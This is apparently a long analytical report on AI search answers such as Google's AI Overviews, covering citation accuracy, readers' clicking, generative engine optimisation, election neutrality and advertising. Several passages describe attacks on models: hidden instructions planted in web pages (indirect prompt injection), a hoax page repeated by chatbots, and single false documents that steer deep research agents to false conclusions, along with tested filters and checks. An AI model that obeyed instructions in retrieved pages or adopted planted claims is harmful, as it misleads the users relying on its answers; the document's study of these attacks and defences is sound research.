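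Harder questions explain some of the gap. The spring health sample contained just 74 Overviews, all for trending searches, whereas the medical benchmark has long questions with many personal details. But when Agnoli and colleagues kept only single questions of 44 words or fewer, the uncorrected support rate rose by less than three points, to 49.9%. Google may also have changed the product over the summer. Much of the rest of the gap probably comes from how the researchers counted.

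*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI-written literature reviews, lets a sentence draw on the citations of its neighbours. This counting rule and three others give very different results when applied to the four sentences of the compost answer, with each sentence as its own bullet point.

| Whose rule | What it counts | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues | Sentences with links, each checked against its own links one page at a time | 1 of 3 (33%) |
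| Liu and colleagues | All sentences, each checked against its own links together | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Patel and colleagues | All sentences, each checked against its own and its neighbours' links | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Xu and colleagues | Single facts, each checked against every page the answer cites | 4 of 5 (80%) |

Under the strictest rule, the sentence about six months and nitrogen fails because no single page contains both facts. Under the most lenient rule, it counts as two supported facts, and the point about chopped peel also passes because it appears on page E. The best rule depends on the purpose. A reader checking a sentence will open the link beside it, so Liu and colleagues' rule is closest to what that reader experiences. Searching every cited page is a better test of whether the model made something up.

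Xu and colleagues also told Grok to leave out advice and instructions. That makes sense for sports and film queries, but much of a health answer is advice. Their method would probably have skipped the instruction to keep the child awake.

Agnoli and colleagues also set aside 2,618 statements because they could not open every cited page and found no support in those they could open. The uncorrected rate would have been 39% if they had counted all of these statements as unsupported and 56% if they had counted them all as supported.

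The automatic judges also differ in strictness. On the 100 hand-checked medical statements, HallOumi found support for 54%, while people found it for 67%. Grok agreed with people on 98 of 100 claims, but those people worked from the references Grok had matched to each claim, so they may have missed whatever it missed. In *DeepTRACE*, the correlation between the automatic judge and human checkers was only 0.62. Running two of these methods on the same set of Overviews would show how much of the disagreement comes from measurement rather than from Google.

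### Whether readers open the links

Citations protect a reader directly only if the reader opens them. Google argued in the Munich case that users could check the sources for themselves.

The field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, in which a browser extension hid Overviews from some users, shows how Overviews affect that habit. People clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search when an Overview was visible and 0.61 times when the extension hid it. Overviews therefore cut these clicks by 38%, a figure that became 39.8% in a June 2026 revision of the paper, according to PPC Land. People clicked through to no outside website in 72% of searches with the Overview and 54% without it. On searches that would not have triggered an Overview, the two groups behaved alike, which is good evidence that the Overviews caused the difference.

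Almost all of the drop came from searches with the Overview at the top of the page, where more than 80% of Overviews appeared. The drop was larger among people over 37 and among those comfortable with AI tools.

Agarwal and Sen did not count clicks on cited links separately, but their figures cover clicks to outside sites from anywhere on the page, so the user opened no outside source in at least 72% of searches with an Overview. Observational data from the Pew Research Center also show low click rates. People who saw an AI summary clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits, half the rate of people who did not see one, as Fortune (2025) reported.

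By a rough calculation, readers' checks give little protection. If 1% of readers open a cited link, as in the Pew data, and check one claim at random, and 11% of claims lack support, a reader discovers an unsupported claim in about one visit in 900. Real readers may do somewhat better by checking claims that look suspicious. But thorough checking is slow, and even the trained raters in the 2023 audit needed about four minutes per answer.

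Citations might even do harm. Agnoli and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted AI answers more when the answers had citations. If few people open the links, that extra trust comes mostly from seeing the citations rather than checking them.

The best argument for citations is that a few careful readers can protect everyone else. People traced the advice about eating rocks to a reprinted joke because the Overview linked to it, and all the audits in this section depended on links. But this kind of checking works less well when answers keep changing. When Xu and colleagues compared Overviews for the same query on different days, the text was identical in 0.06% of pairs and the set of links was identical in 0.24%, so a reader who reports an error may be describing an answer that nobody else will see in that form.

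Google is in a better position than its users to do this checking. It could run a test like Grok's before showing an Overview and remove the claims that no cited page backs. This test would probably have caught the error about Artemis II, but it would have let through the advice to eat rocks.

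## Web pages written to influence the answer

The advice to eat rocks came from a reprinted joke, but other people write pages specifically to change what AI answers recommend.

A chat model that never searches is less exposed to web pages written to influence its answers, because pages published after its training can't affect it. When a model searches, a page published this morning can appear in its input alongside the operator's system prompt, and the model could mistake a sentence on the page for an instruction. It could also take a page's self-praise as fact. If a kettle maker writes on its page that its kettle is the best on the market, that is evidence only of what the company claims.

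The platform isn't paid when people write web pages to influence its answers. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, therefore treat this as a platform security problem, whereas paid advertising calls for disclosure.

### Clear pages, false pages and hidden instructions

Generative engine optimisation means writing or altering web pages so that AI answers cite or recommend them. Much of it is harmless. The kettle maker might move the price and boiling time out of a brochure and onto the product page, where the model can find them. Shoppers then get a more complete answer, and nothing on the page is false.

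Other pages contain made-up claims. In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain posted an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He invented a contest in South Dakota and put himself first. Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, according to Gizmodo. A kettle maker does the commercial equivalent when it publishes a "best kettles" list and ranks its own kettle first.

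A page can also carry instructions addressed to the model, sometimes in text that human visitors cannot see. In 2023 Greshake and colleagues named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's then new AI search product. Text on a page the chatbot was reading could change how it treated the user, even though the user had typed nothing unusual. In later experiments by Nestaas and colleagues, AI systems recommended a fictitious camera 59.4% of the time with planted text, up from 34.0% without it. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) calls this the strongest published demonstration across several systems, though the products have changed since.

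Martinez proposes four tests for telling optimisation from manipulation. The facts must stay true. The statistics and reviews must be real, so even a well-written page fails if it invents one statistic. The page must inform readers rather than command the model. Finally, it must disclose its commercial interest and treat competitors fairly.

### What optimisation achieves

The term "generative engine optimization" comes from *GEO* (Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues, 2023). They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, a question and the top five Google results, rewrote one of the five, and measured each source's share of the answer, giving more weight to text near the top. Adding quotations worked best, raising the rewritten source's share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. Stuffing the page with keywords, an old search trick, lowered the share from 19.3% to 17.7%. The five shares add up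 to 100%, so when one source gains, the others together lose the same amount.

The 41% comes from an experiment that guaranteed the model would read the rewritten page, though marketers often present it as a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) instead made pages compete for retrieval among 171,003 documents. In that test, rewriting the body text reduced a page's presence among the final ten candidates by 16% and its citations by 6%, although the rewritten pages that reached the final ten did somewhat better than before.

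Other evidence also suggests that the gains are modest. In a 2025 benchmark that Martinez reviews, only 3 of 54 combinations of technique and subject area gave a significant improvement, and gains shrank as more competitors adopted the same technique. Sielinski adds that Aggarwal and colleagues published no confidence intervals. When Sielinski measured one AI search product, the confidence interval for a domain's share of citations was often 5 to 7 percentage points wide, enough to hide a small gain or create the appearance of one.

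Models most consistently favour pages that answer the question directly and appear near the top of their input. In one experiment that Martinez describes, direct relevance often influenced them more than the signs of credibility that people look for, such as scientific references. This helps explain the hot-dog hoax, since Germain's title matched the question almost word for word.

Optimising a page to get more space in an answer need not make the answer worse. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare pages that got a lot of space in an answer with pages that got little. The model turned the differences into rules, such as covering every main aspect of the topic, and the researchers rewrote pages to follow them. When a small Gemini model answered research questions, a rewritten page's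 share of the answer rose from 20% to 44%. The answers also covered slightly more of the expected key points (42.4%, up from 40.3%). Planting instructions for the model in a page raised its share less, to 31%, and lowered coverage of the key points to 39.0%.

With a small Claude model, though, the same rewriting cut precision (a measure of how faithfully answers use their sources) from 96.5% to 85.0%. All the models in this test are now old, and each answer drew on only five pages. Even where the answers improved, a page's win was evidence only that its owner used better rewriting software.

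Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, ran a more realistic test with current chatbots. They published pages for 80 fictional brands, each with six versions of one product. The versions had identical specifications and nearly identical prices, so only the descriptions and customer reviews differed substantially. One version was the unoptimised original, and the other five each came from a different optimisation method. The researchers gave the links to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and asked each for a ranking.

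If wording made no difference, each version would come first about 17% of the time. Text revised by CORE, a method that repeatedly edits text in response to a model's rankings, came first for 66% to 76% of brands, while the original text came first for 0% to 10%. Because the products were identical, a reader who relied on such a ranking would be choosing between them based on their sales copy.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, put the original first for 45% of brands and CORE first for under 3%. It received the text directly instead of through links, but the other four models that did so all preferred CORE, so the difference probably comes from Claude and not from the set-up. Developers therefore seem able to change how susceptible a model is to sales copy.

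CORE's advantage on Gemini also depended on the order of the links. With equal prices, it won 82.5% of the time when the links were in random order, but under 30% in either of two fixed orders. Kong and colleagues supplied the links, so they did not test whether an ordinary search would have found the pages.

### Machine-written sources

Language models have made it easy to produce such pages in bulk. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured how often AI search cites machine-written text. They submitted 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four products and collected 26,266 cited pages. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified about 16% of the 19,154 pages they could read as machine-written. The rate was 27.8% for Microsoft's Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

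The true share is probably higher. Pangram wrongly flagged none of 200 human-written texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. If it missed the same proportion of AI-generated pages among those cited, the overall share would be about 23%. ChatGPT's figure is also an underestimate because its denominator includes pages that the researchers could not read.

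A machine-written page can be accurate, and Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check the pages' accuracy or their owners' motives. Some of the flagged pages were in PubMed Central, a US government archive of medical papers. The audit shows that none of the four products keeps machine-written pages out of its citations, so anyone who mass-produces promotional pages could get them cited.

### One false document

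In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage a single false document can do. For each of 100 research tasks, they picked a conclusion they had confirmed was false and had a language model write documents supporting it. They inserted these into the search results of two open-source deep research agents, each running on three models.

The share of reports that reached the false conclusion rose from zero with no false document to 54.7% with one. Adding more false documents made little difference, with 61.0% for three and 58.3% for five.

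Presentation mattered more than quantity. Documents styled as scientific papers succeeded 61.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for social media posts. Timing mattered most. A document that appeared just before the agent wrote its report succeeded 85.5% of the time, compared with 40.5% for one present from the start, presumably because the agent did no further research that might have contradicted it.

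Zhu and colleagues kept only documents that five models, including the three inside the agents, all identified as false when asked to check them. But the same models accepted the documents' conclusions when asked to write a report.

Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. The researchers had to supply the documents as the user's own files, which an assistant has more reason to trust than a stranger's web page, so the rates from the open web could be lower.

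### How this differs from search spam

Search engines have fought manipulative pages for decades. Google's spam policies list many of the old tricks, including white text on a white background, pages stuffed with keywords, and paid links. In May 2026 Google clarified that these policies also cover AI answers (PPC Land, 2026). Some of the old defences still work. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) cites research in which the retrieval stage blocked 98.2% of traditional search spam, although tactics aimed at language models still got through.

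Old spam had to reach a high rank and then convince a person, who could see an odd web address and had nine other results to choose from. An AI answer largely removes the second obstacle. People who asked Google got the hot-dog ranking as Google's own summary, whereas anyone who found it through a link would have seen that it was on Germain's own website, with Germain at the top. Hidden text has also become more dangerous, because a language model may follow instructions in it, while an old ranking program could only count the words.

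Google has had some success against self-serving lists. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that 83% of AI answers citing such a list left out the company that wrote it. Schwartz (2026), in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*, reports that Mueller, who works at Google, predicted in October 2026 that its systems would eventually catch these tactics. Users may be misled before then, since Germain's page took only a day to work.

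### Defences

Trusting some sources more than others is the simplest defence. Gemini Deep Research did this to some extent, adopting the false conclusion in 54% of reports when the documents named a prestigious institution and in 8% when they named an obscure one. But those names appeared only in the documents' own text, where anyone can claim a prestigious affiliation. Evidence from outside the page, such as which established sites link to it, is harder to fake.

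An operator can also filter pages before the model reads them. For 247 queries, Zheng and colleagues rewrote one of five source pages twice, once with its facts intact and once with a false claim added. General safety filters barely reduced the false claim's success, because they screen for toxic or dangerous text, not factual errors. A small filter that the researchers trained on such rewrites cut it by almost half, with almost no loss of answer quality. But that filter detects a style of writing, not whether a claim is true, so a plainly written lie might get past it.

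| Defence | Who tested it | False claim succeeds without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two general safety filters | Zheng and colleagues | 55.7% | 52.5% and 54.0% |
| Filter trained on false rewrites | Zheng and colleagues | 55.7% | 29.2% |
| Telling the agent to verify its evidence | Zhu and colleagues | 60–76% | 37–57% |
| A second agent that checks the finished report | Zhu and colleagues | 60–76% | 20–58% |
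| Both of Zhu and colleagues' measures | Zhu and colleagues | 60–76% | 15–62% |

The ranges in the table cover three models. Combining the two checks helped two of them, but the third did worse than with either check alone, possibly because the second agent searched the same contaminated collection and found the false documents again.

Cross-checking works only if the sources are independent. Suppose one page in 20 about a product carries a planted claim. If the model accepts a claim only when it appears on two unrelated pages, the chance that both are planted is one in 400. If the same company wrote both pages, the chance is still about one in 20, and a company using a language model can write the second page with almost no effort.

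Fact-checking also does not stop persuasion. Kong and colleagues used a program to flag numbers that a product's specifications did not support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". The program flagged all 80 descriptions from a method that adds statistics, and ranking flagged products last eliminated that method's wins. But the program flagged only one of CORE's 80 descriptions. A stricter filter against promotional language might catch more of them, but Martinez warns that it could also penalise small publishers who describe their products honestly.

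Developers can counter hidden instructions by marking retrieved text as material to read and training the model not to follow instructions in it. Martinez recommends this but reports no measurement of how well it works. It would not have stopped the hot-dog hoax, because Germain's article contained no instructions to the model. Cross-checking would have found no other page that confirmed or contradicted the article, so the best response was to decline to name anyone. When Gizmodo later repeated the question, Google's Overview answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating.

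## Neutrality when one answer replaces a list of links

A good enough fact-checker could have caught Thomas Germain's hoax, because whether his hot-dog contest took place is a matter of fact. Facts alone can't settle whether governments should tax carbon (charge for fossil fuels according to the carbon dioxide they release), because people who agree on every fact can still disagree about how to weigh a warmer climate in 2080 against fuel bills today. An AI answer to such a question should be neutral, but people use "neutral" to mean at least four different things.

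### Four meanings of neutrality

Suppose someone asks a search engine whether the United States should tax carbon, and the system fetches ten pages of similar quality. Seven favour the tax and three oppose it.

Equal treatment of sources means applying the same rules to every page, whatever it concludes and whoever owns it. Self-preferencing, where an operator moves its own products up the results, breaks equal treatment. Balance between views means giving each side's case similar space and care. An answer has no detectable lean if readers can't tell which side it favours. Silence means showing no AI answer.

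| Meaning | What the user gets | The obvious complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment of sources | About 70% of the text argues for the tax, like 70% of the pages | A side can win space by publishing more pages |
| Balance between views | Half the text argues for the tax and half against | Each opposing page gets over twice the weight of each supporting page |
| No detectable lean | One sentence: a carbon tax has advantages and disadvantages | The user learns nothing |
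| Silence | The ten links | Seven of the ten still favour the tax |

An answer can't give equal space to both sides and equal space to every page unless the pages split evenly. If seven pages support a claim and three oppose it, giving each side half the answer leaves 16.7% of it for each opposing page and 7.1% for each supporting page.

Balance can mislead when the question is factual. If someone asks whether the climate is warming, an answer that gives half its space to denial suggests that the evidence is evenly split. Applying the same rules to both sides works better, provided those rules reward evidence. Many political questions mix facts and values. How far a carbon tax would cut emissions is a factual question, even if the estimates vary, while how much to sacrifice for people not yet born is a question of values. A good answer can report the estimates plainly and balance competing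 views only on the question of values.

Politicians can make a fact look like an opinion by disputing it. Donald Trump still says the 2020 presidential election was rigged, so the question of who won is politically sensitive. But Joe Biden won, and courts have repeatedly rejected Trump's claim, so the question has a plain answer.

### What a list of links leaves to the reader

A results page with ten links leads to ten authors writing under their own names, so someone who opens two conflicting pages can see that there is a dispute. When a single answer replaces the links, the model determines how much space each view gets, which argument comes first, and whether an economist "shows" something or "claims" it.

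A list of links was never neutral either, because ranking affects which pages people open. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida et al., 2026) cites experiments in which biased rankings shifted the voting intentions of up to 20% of undecided voters. But a reader who distrusted the ranking could still scroll down to other results.

In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) ran 13,777 articles from 15 American news outlets through the AI summarisers in three web browsers, and used a language model to rate the political slant of each article and summary. About 31% of the slanted articles became less slanted when summarised, while only 2.6% of the neutral ones became slanted.

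The softening was uneven, though. The summarisers toned down 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans but only 22.6% of articles hostile to them. For Democrats the two figures were almost equal (34.9% and 33.3%). Xia and colleagues think the difference may come from how the original articles expressed their partisanship. If so, a program can treat every article alike and still produce lopsided results, so equal treatment again conflicts with avoiding a lean.

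Softening a partisan article's language also removes the tone by which readers could have recognised it as partisan, so its claims read as calmly as everything else in the answer.

### How far a one-sided summary moves readers

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the stance of a summary affects what users think. The researchers showed 2,004 people mock results pages on four publicly debated health topics. Some pages had an AI summary, at the top or in the middle, that stressed either benefits or harms. A control group saw no summary. The researchers registered their main hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

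People's attitudes moved towards whatever the summary stressed, by 0.25 standard deviations when it stressed benefits and 0.27 when it stressed harms. A shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Two groups that read opposite summaries would end up about half a standard deviation apart.

The summaries had weaker effects on what people intended to do and which policies they supported. Summaries stressing harms shifted both by a little over 0.2 standard deviations, but those stressing benefits had no significant effect on either. Putting the summary at the top strengthened only its effect on attitudes, and that difference was significant only for summaries stressing harms.

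Summaries about benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic and on those who trusted AI. This is worrying for a search engine, since people often search because they know little about a topic.

The summaries in this experiment were deliberately one-sided, and a slight lean would presumably have less effect. The control group saw no summary, so the experiment doesn't show whether a one-sided paragraph written by a person would have had the same effect in the same box. But one-sided answers are common enough to worry about. *DeepTRACE*, the 2025 audit of AI search products, often found them on debate questions. A results page also has only one Overview, while a slanted newspaper competes with newspapers that have other slants.

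### Maximum equal approval

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a testable definition of neutrality. Researchers ask people on both sides of an issue how much they approve of an answer. The neutral answer is the one that both sides approve of as much as possible and about equally.

Let *s₁* and *s₂* be the two sides' average approval scores for an answer *y*. First discard every answer that some other answer beats with one side without losing ground with the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, *P*. The neutral answer, *N*, is the one on the frontier with the least imbalance:

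*N = arg min f(s₁(y), s₂(y)), over all y in P*

Here "arg min" means "the answer that makes this smallest", and *f* is a measure of imbalance. Stray and colleagues mainly use the plain difference, |*s₁* − *s₂*|. Here are some invented scores for five answers to the carbon tax question:

| Answer | Supporters of the tax | Opponents | Difference | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the tax | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.31 | Yes |
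| Leans towards the tax | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 | Yes |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Argues against the tax | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | Yes |
| Declines to discuss it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | No |

Declining to discuss the tax gives perfect equality, but both sides prefer the two-paragraph answer, so the first step eliminates the refusal. Of the four remaining answers, the two-paragraph one has the smallest difference between the sides and counts as neutral. Eliminating useless answers is this method's main advantage over only checking for a lean, because a useless answer may not lean either way.

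To test the definition, Stray and colleagues chose 20 divisive US issues and took 200 questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry. Five AI models answered each question in their own way. One of them, GPT-5.4, also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced one with a short paragraph per side. The researchers then asked 7,434 Americans for their own positions and had each rate four answers without knowing which model wrote them.

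| Answer | Approval from the liberal side | Approval from the conservative side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.48 | 0.74 |
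| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.69 | 0.68 |

These scores are averages on a scale where 0.5 is the midpoint and 0.75 means "agree" with the statement "I approve of this AI response". Approval of the balanced answers was fairly lukewarm, but in each group it was only about 8% lower than approval of an answer that took the group's side. By the formula, the balanced answer was the neutral one on 60% of the issues, and no other answer was neutral on more than 15%.

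Balanced answers did worse on some issues than on average. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion when they got the balanced answer instead of their own side's, and liberals' approval fell by 14% on moving police funding to social services. Some people objected to hearing the other side at all, including one who wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin".

Four of the five default answers pleased liberals more than conservatives. Grok's showed almost no lean on average because its liberal lean on some issues, such as abortion, offset its conservative lean on others, such as deportation. Its answers reached the frontier on only one issue in 20. The models are no longer the newest, and the study tested them outside a search engine, so it can't show which way AI Overviews lean.

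### Objections to neutrality by approval

The most serious problem is that approval doesn't measure whether an answer is true. If many opponents of a carbon tax overestimate what it would cost them, including the correct figure may lower their approval of an answer, which would then score higher without it. Stray and colleagues limit their definition to disputes about values for this reason. They also suggest that requiring approval from both sides will encourage factual answers. That could discourage falsehoods that only one side believes, but not those that both sides believe.

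The result also depends on how the researchers divide people. Stray and colleagues sort them by their position on each issue, because views on labour unions and the death penalty, for example, don't follow the liberal-conservative divide closely. A company that sorted users by party would be balancing the wrong groups on those questions. Splitting people for or against a carbon tax also groups opponents who think it too weak with opponents who think climate policy is a waste of money. The formula can handle more than two groups, but someone has to decide which groups to include.

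Fringe views are another problem for the formula. Suppose 95% of people hold one view and 5% another. An answer that scores 0.80 with the majority and 0.40 with the minority has an average approval of 0.78. If the alternative scores 0.60 with both, the formula picks it, which raises the minority's approval by 0.20 but lowers the average to 0.60. Stray and colleagues allow for approval in proportion to each group's size instead, which solves this problem but gives a small group less protection even when it is right.

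The definition also assumes that everyone gets the same answer. A company that can guess a user's politics could tell liberals what liberals like (0.75 approval) and conservatives what conservatives like (0.74), and both groups would approve of that more than of the balanced answer.

A Princeton University audit, the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), found a slight drift in that direction. In the last days before the November 2026 midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states put the same political questions to their own accounts. They asked each question twice with the chatbot's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges scored the answers from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans) without knowing which had used memory.

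With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. This effect is tiny, and the results are preliminary. Some individual answers moved much further. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory, but with memory the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. ChatGPT's answers vary from run to run, so part of this difference could be chance.

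### Audits before elections

Damião and colleagues published their audit in March 2026, using data from the week before the European Parliament and US presidential elections of 2024. Their automated browsers searched Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo for neutral queries such as "european parliament parties". They also asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot similar questions, then counted which parties, politicians and issues appeared.

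Calling the counts biased requires a standard for what unbiased counts would look like. Every party could get equal mention, or mentions could follow the last election, the polls or press coverage. On Google, the radical right's share of party mentions was 32 percentage points above its share of the previous vote, 30 above its polling and 17 above its share of media coverage. It was over-represented by every standard, which makes the finding fairly robust. ChatGPT mentioned the radical right more than votes or polls would justify but no more than the press did, so whether it was biased depends on the standard.

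In the United States, Google mentioned the two parties about equally. However, when the query was about election issues, 83% of the issues in its results mattered more to Republican voters. Leaving out the economy reduced this to 62%. The other search engines were more balanced.

The audit counted mentions without checking whether they were favorable, and many headlines about the radical right may have been critical. It also included only 205 chatbot answers, from models that are now old. Even so, its results weaken the idea that removing the AI answer and leaving the links makes a search engine neutral.

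*Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) gave three newer models official statements from parties in the 2025 German and Dutch elections and asked them to explain where each party stood. This resembles what a search system does after fetching pages. In the German test, the models scored 98% on impartiality, defined as avoiding praise, criticism and loaded language.

The models' overall scores averaged 97% with clear statements, 85% with vague ones and 80% when the evidence contained contradictory passages. The models also tended to soften strong political language, which can make a radical party sound more moderate than it is. Some failures changed when the researchers replaced party names with anonymous labels, so the models were probably filling gaps with what they had already learned about the parties.

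An answer can treat people unequally by language as well as by political side. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes an audit of 151,872 election answers from seven products, including AI Overviews and AI Mode, which found significant gaps between answers to English and Spanish questions. An answer that gives a Spanish-speaking voter the wrong deadline could affect who votes, even if its wording favours no party.

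Whether a chatbot outright endorses a candidate seems to depend on the product. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were recommending candidates before the midterms. In the Princeton audit, only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate, both with memory on.

### Withholding answers on political queries

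Google has often kept its AI products from answering questions about elections. It announced restrictions for its Gemini chatbot in December 2023 and extended them to AI Overviews in August 2024. Google explained that people rely on it for current information about candidates, voting and results, and that the technology could make mistakes, especially when news was breaking.

By 2026, Google's policy on AI answers about elections differed between products. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) reported a quick test in June in which Google's default search still left out these answers, while AI Mode and the Gemini app gave them. In September, *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) announced that Google would put official voting information and live results into AI Mode and AI Overviews, and did not mention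 withholding anything.

OpenAI and Anthropic let their chatbots discuss elections and direct users to voting information from a non-profit, Democracy Works. Google has a better reason for caution than they do, because people who use its default results page haven't chosen to ask a chatbot.

Withholding an AI answer makes most sense while facts are changing. *Google Search clicks to news publishers rose 8x on Election Day* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that Google showed live results and news stories that day in place of AI Overviews. The share of searches leading to a click on a news site rose from 2.6% to 6.3%. People want news on Election Day anyway, so the missing Overviews may explain only part of the rise. An AI answer that named the wrong winner that night could have done real damage, and live results served voters better. Withholding the answer also protects readers from the kind of influence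 that Xu, Dash and colleagues measured, and Google from accusations of bias.

The case for showing links instead of an answer is weaker for routine questions about voting. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports that Google began replacing many of its written election answers with bare lists of links in February 2026, in the middle of the group's tests. Before the change, 55.6% of Google's answers mentioned the state's official election website. Afterwards none did, partly because a bare list has no sentence that could recommend a site. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, which left voters to choose among more pages with less help.

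States United also found that factual errors fell from 6.9% of Google's answers in autumn 2025 to zero in early 2026. Some of the later answers were only links, which could hardly contain an error. ChatGPT's fall from 8.2% to zero is better evidence that the models improved, at least on basic questions about three states. As written answers become more accurate, voters lose more when Google withholds them.

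When States United asked Google's AI why the format had changed, the reasons it gave included accuracy and making money. This answer is weak evidence of Google's motives, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without any information about the company's decisions.

Declining to answer is an editorial choice because someone decides which questions go unanswered. In late October 2026, days before the midterms, Google's AI Mode told American users that Trump had won the 2016 and 2024 presidential elections, but when they asked about 2020, it sent them to official records without naming Biden. *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* (Bickerton, 2026) reports Google's explanation that its systems check election answers against news reports or Associated Press data for recent contests and historical records for older ones. Google said there was a "technical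 gap" for 2020 and for the 2022 Senate races. It fixed the 2020 answer within about a day.

Google's explanation is plausible, especially since the gap also covered races with no connection to Trump. But Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, points out that journalists who asked from other countries got a straight answer, that Google did not explain why, and that nobody outside the company can check its account. Trump had also been boasting that month about his influence over Google. If AI Mode had declined to name any president, people might have found it unhelpful, but few would have called it partisan.

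That suggests testing any policy of withholding answers by changing the year, party or country in the question and seeing whether the model still answers. A company could publish its list of withheld topics and let outsiders run the test. Without such a list, outsiders have to notice changes themselves. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) questioned 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024 and found abrupt shifts in their election answers, some without any announced update.

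Refusing to answer one question also doesn't remove a model's assumptions from its other answers. Many of those models declined to predict the election winner. Cen and colleagues then asked them how different groups of voters would respond to exit polls, and worked out which winner the replies implied. The implied winner was sometimes Kamala Harris and sometimes Trump, depending on the exit poll question.

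### The White House order and company bias tests

In July 2025 the White House ordered government contractors to use "ideologically neutral" AI. Stray and colleagues write that AI companies responded by tuning their models against various tests of neutrality. The order doesn't directly control what a search engine shows the public, but a company that sells a model to the government and also uses it in search has a reason to tune it once for both.

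The companies describe their aims differently. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) promises to keep ChatGPT "objective by default" and not to hide relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge people. According to Bernard, Anthropic trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour, which is closer to balance between views. Google did not discuss bias in the elections statement that Bernard reviewed in June.

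Stray and colleagues criticise OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic for keeping important details of their neutrality tests private, considering only the American liberal-conservative divide and not asking people to rate the answers. A company that writes its own test can also choose a definition of neutrality that its model already meets.

OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals to discuss some political topics against a model. Bernard doubts that refusing is a sign of bias, and a model that refuses both sides equally favours neither. But if a model declines 30% of requests to argue for a carbon tax and 5% of requests to argue against one, the 25-point difference shows a lean that no single answer would reveal. A test that only adds up refusals would miss this lean, and would penalise a search engine for declining to answer on election night.

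Testing the model alone would also have missed Google's problem with the 2020 election. In *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, Katz (2026) found that the Gemini app named Biden as the winner while AI Mode was declining to name one.

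## How search companies earn money from AI answers

Companies pay to advertise beside AI answers about phones and hotels. Fewer people check these answers for bias than check answers about elections, where voters on both sides look for it.

Sergey Brin and Larry Page expected advertising-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". They wrote this in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), which describes their prototype, a few months before they founded Google. For example, the prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, and they doubted that a search engine paid to show phone ads could justify that result to its advertisers.

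Brin and Page were more worried about bias that nobody would notice. A search engine could slightly raise the scores of friendly companies and slightly lower their competitors' scores. They thought this would be very hard to detect and could still affect the market. They also pointed out that the better a search engine is, the fewer ads people need to find what they want.

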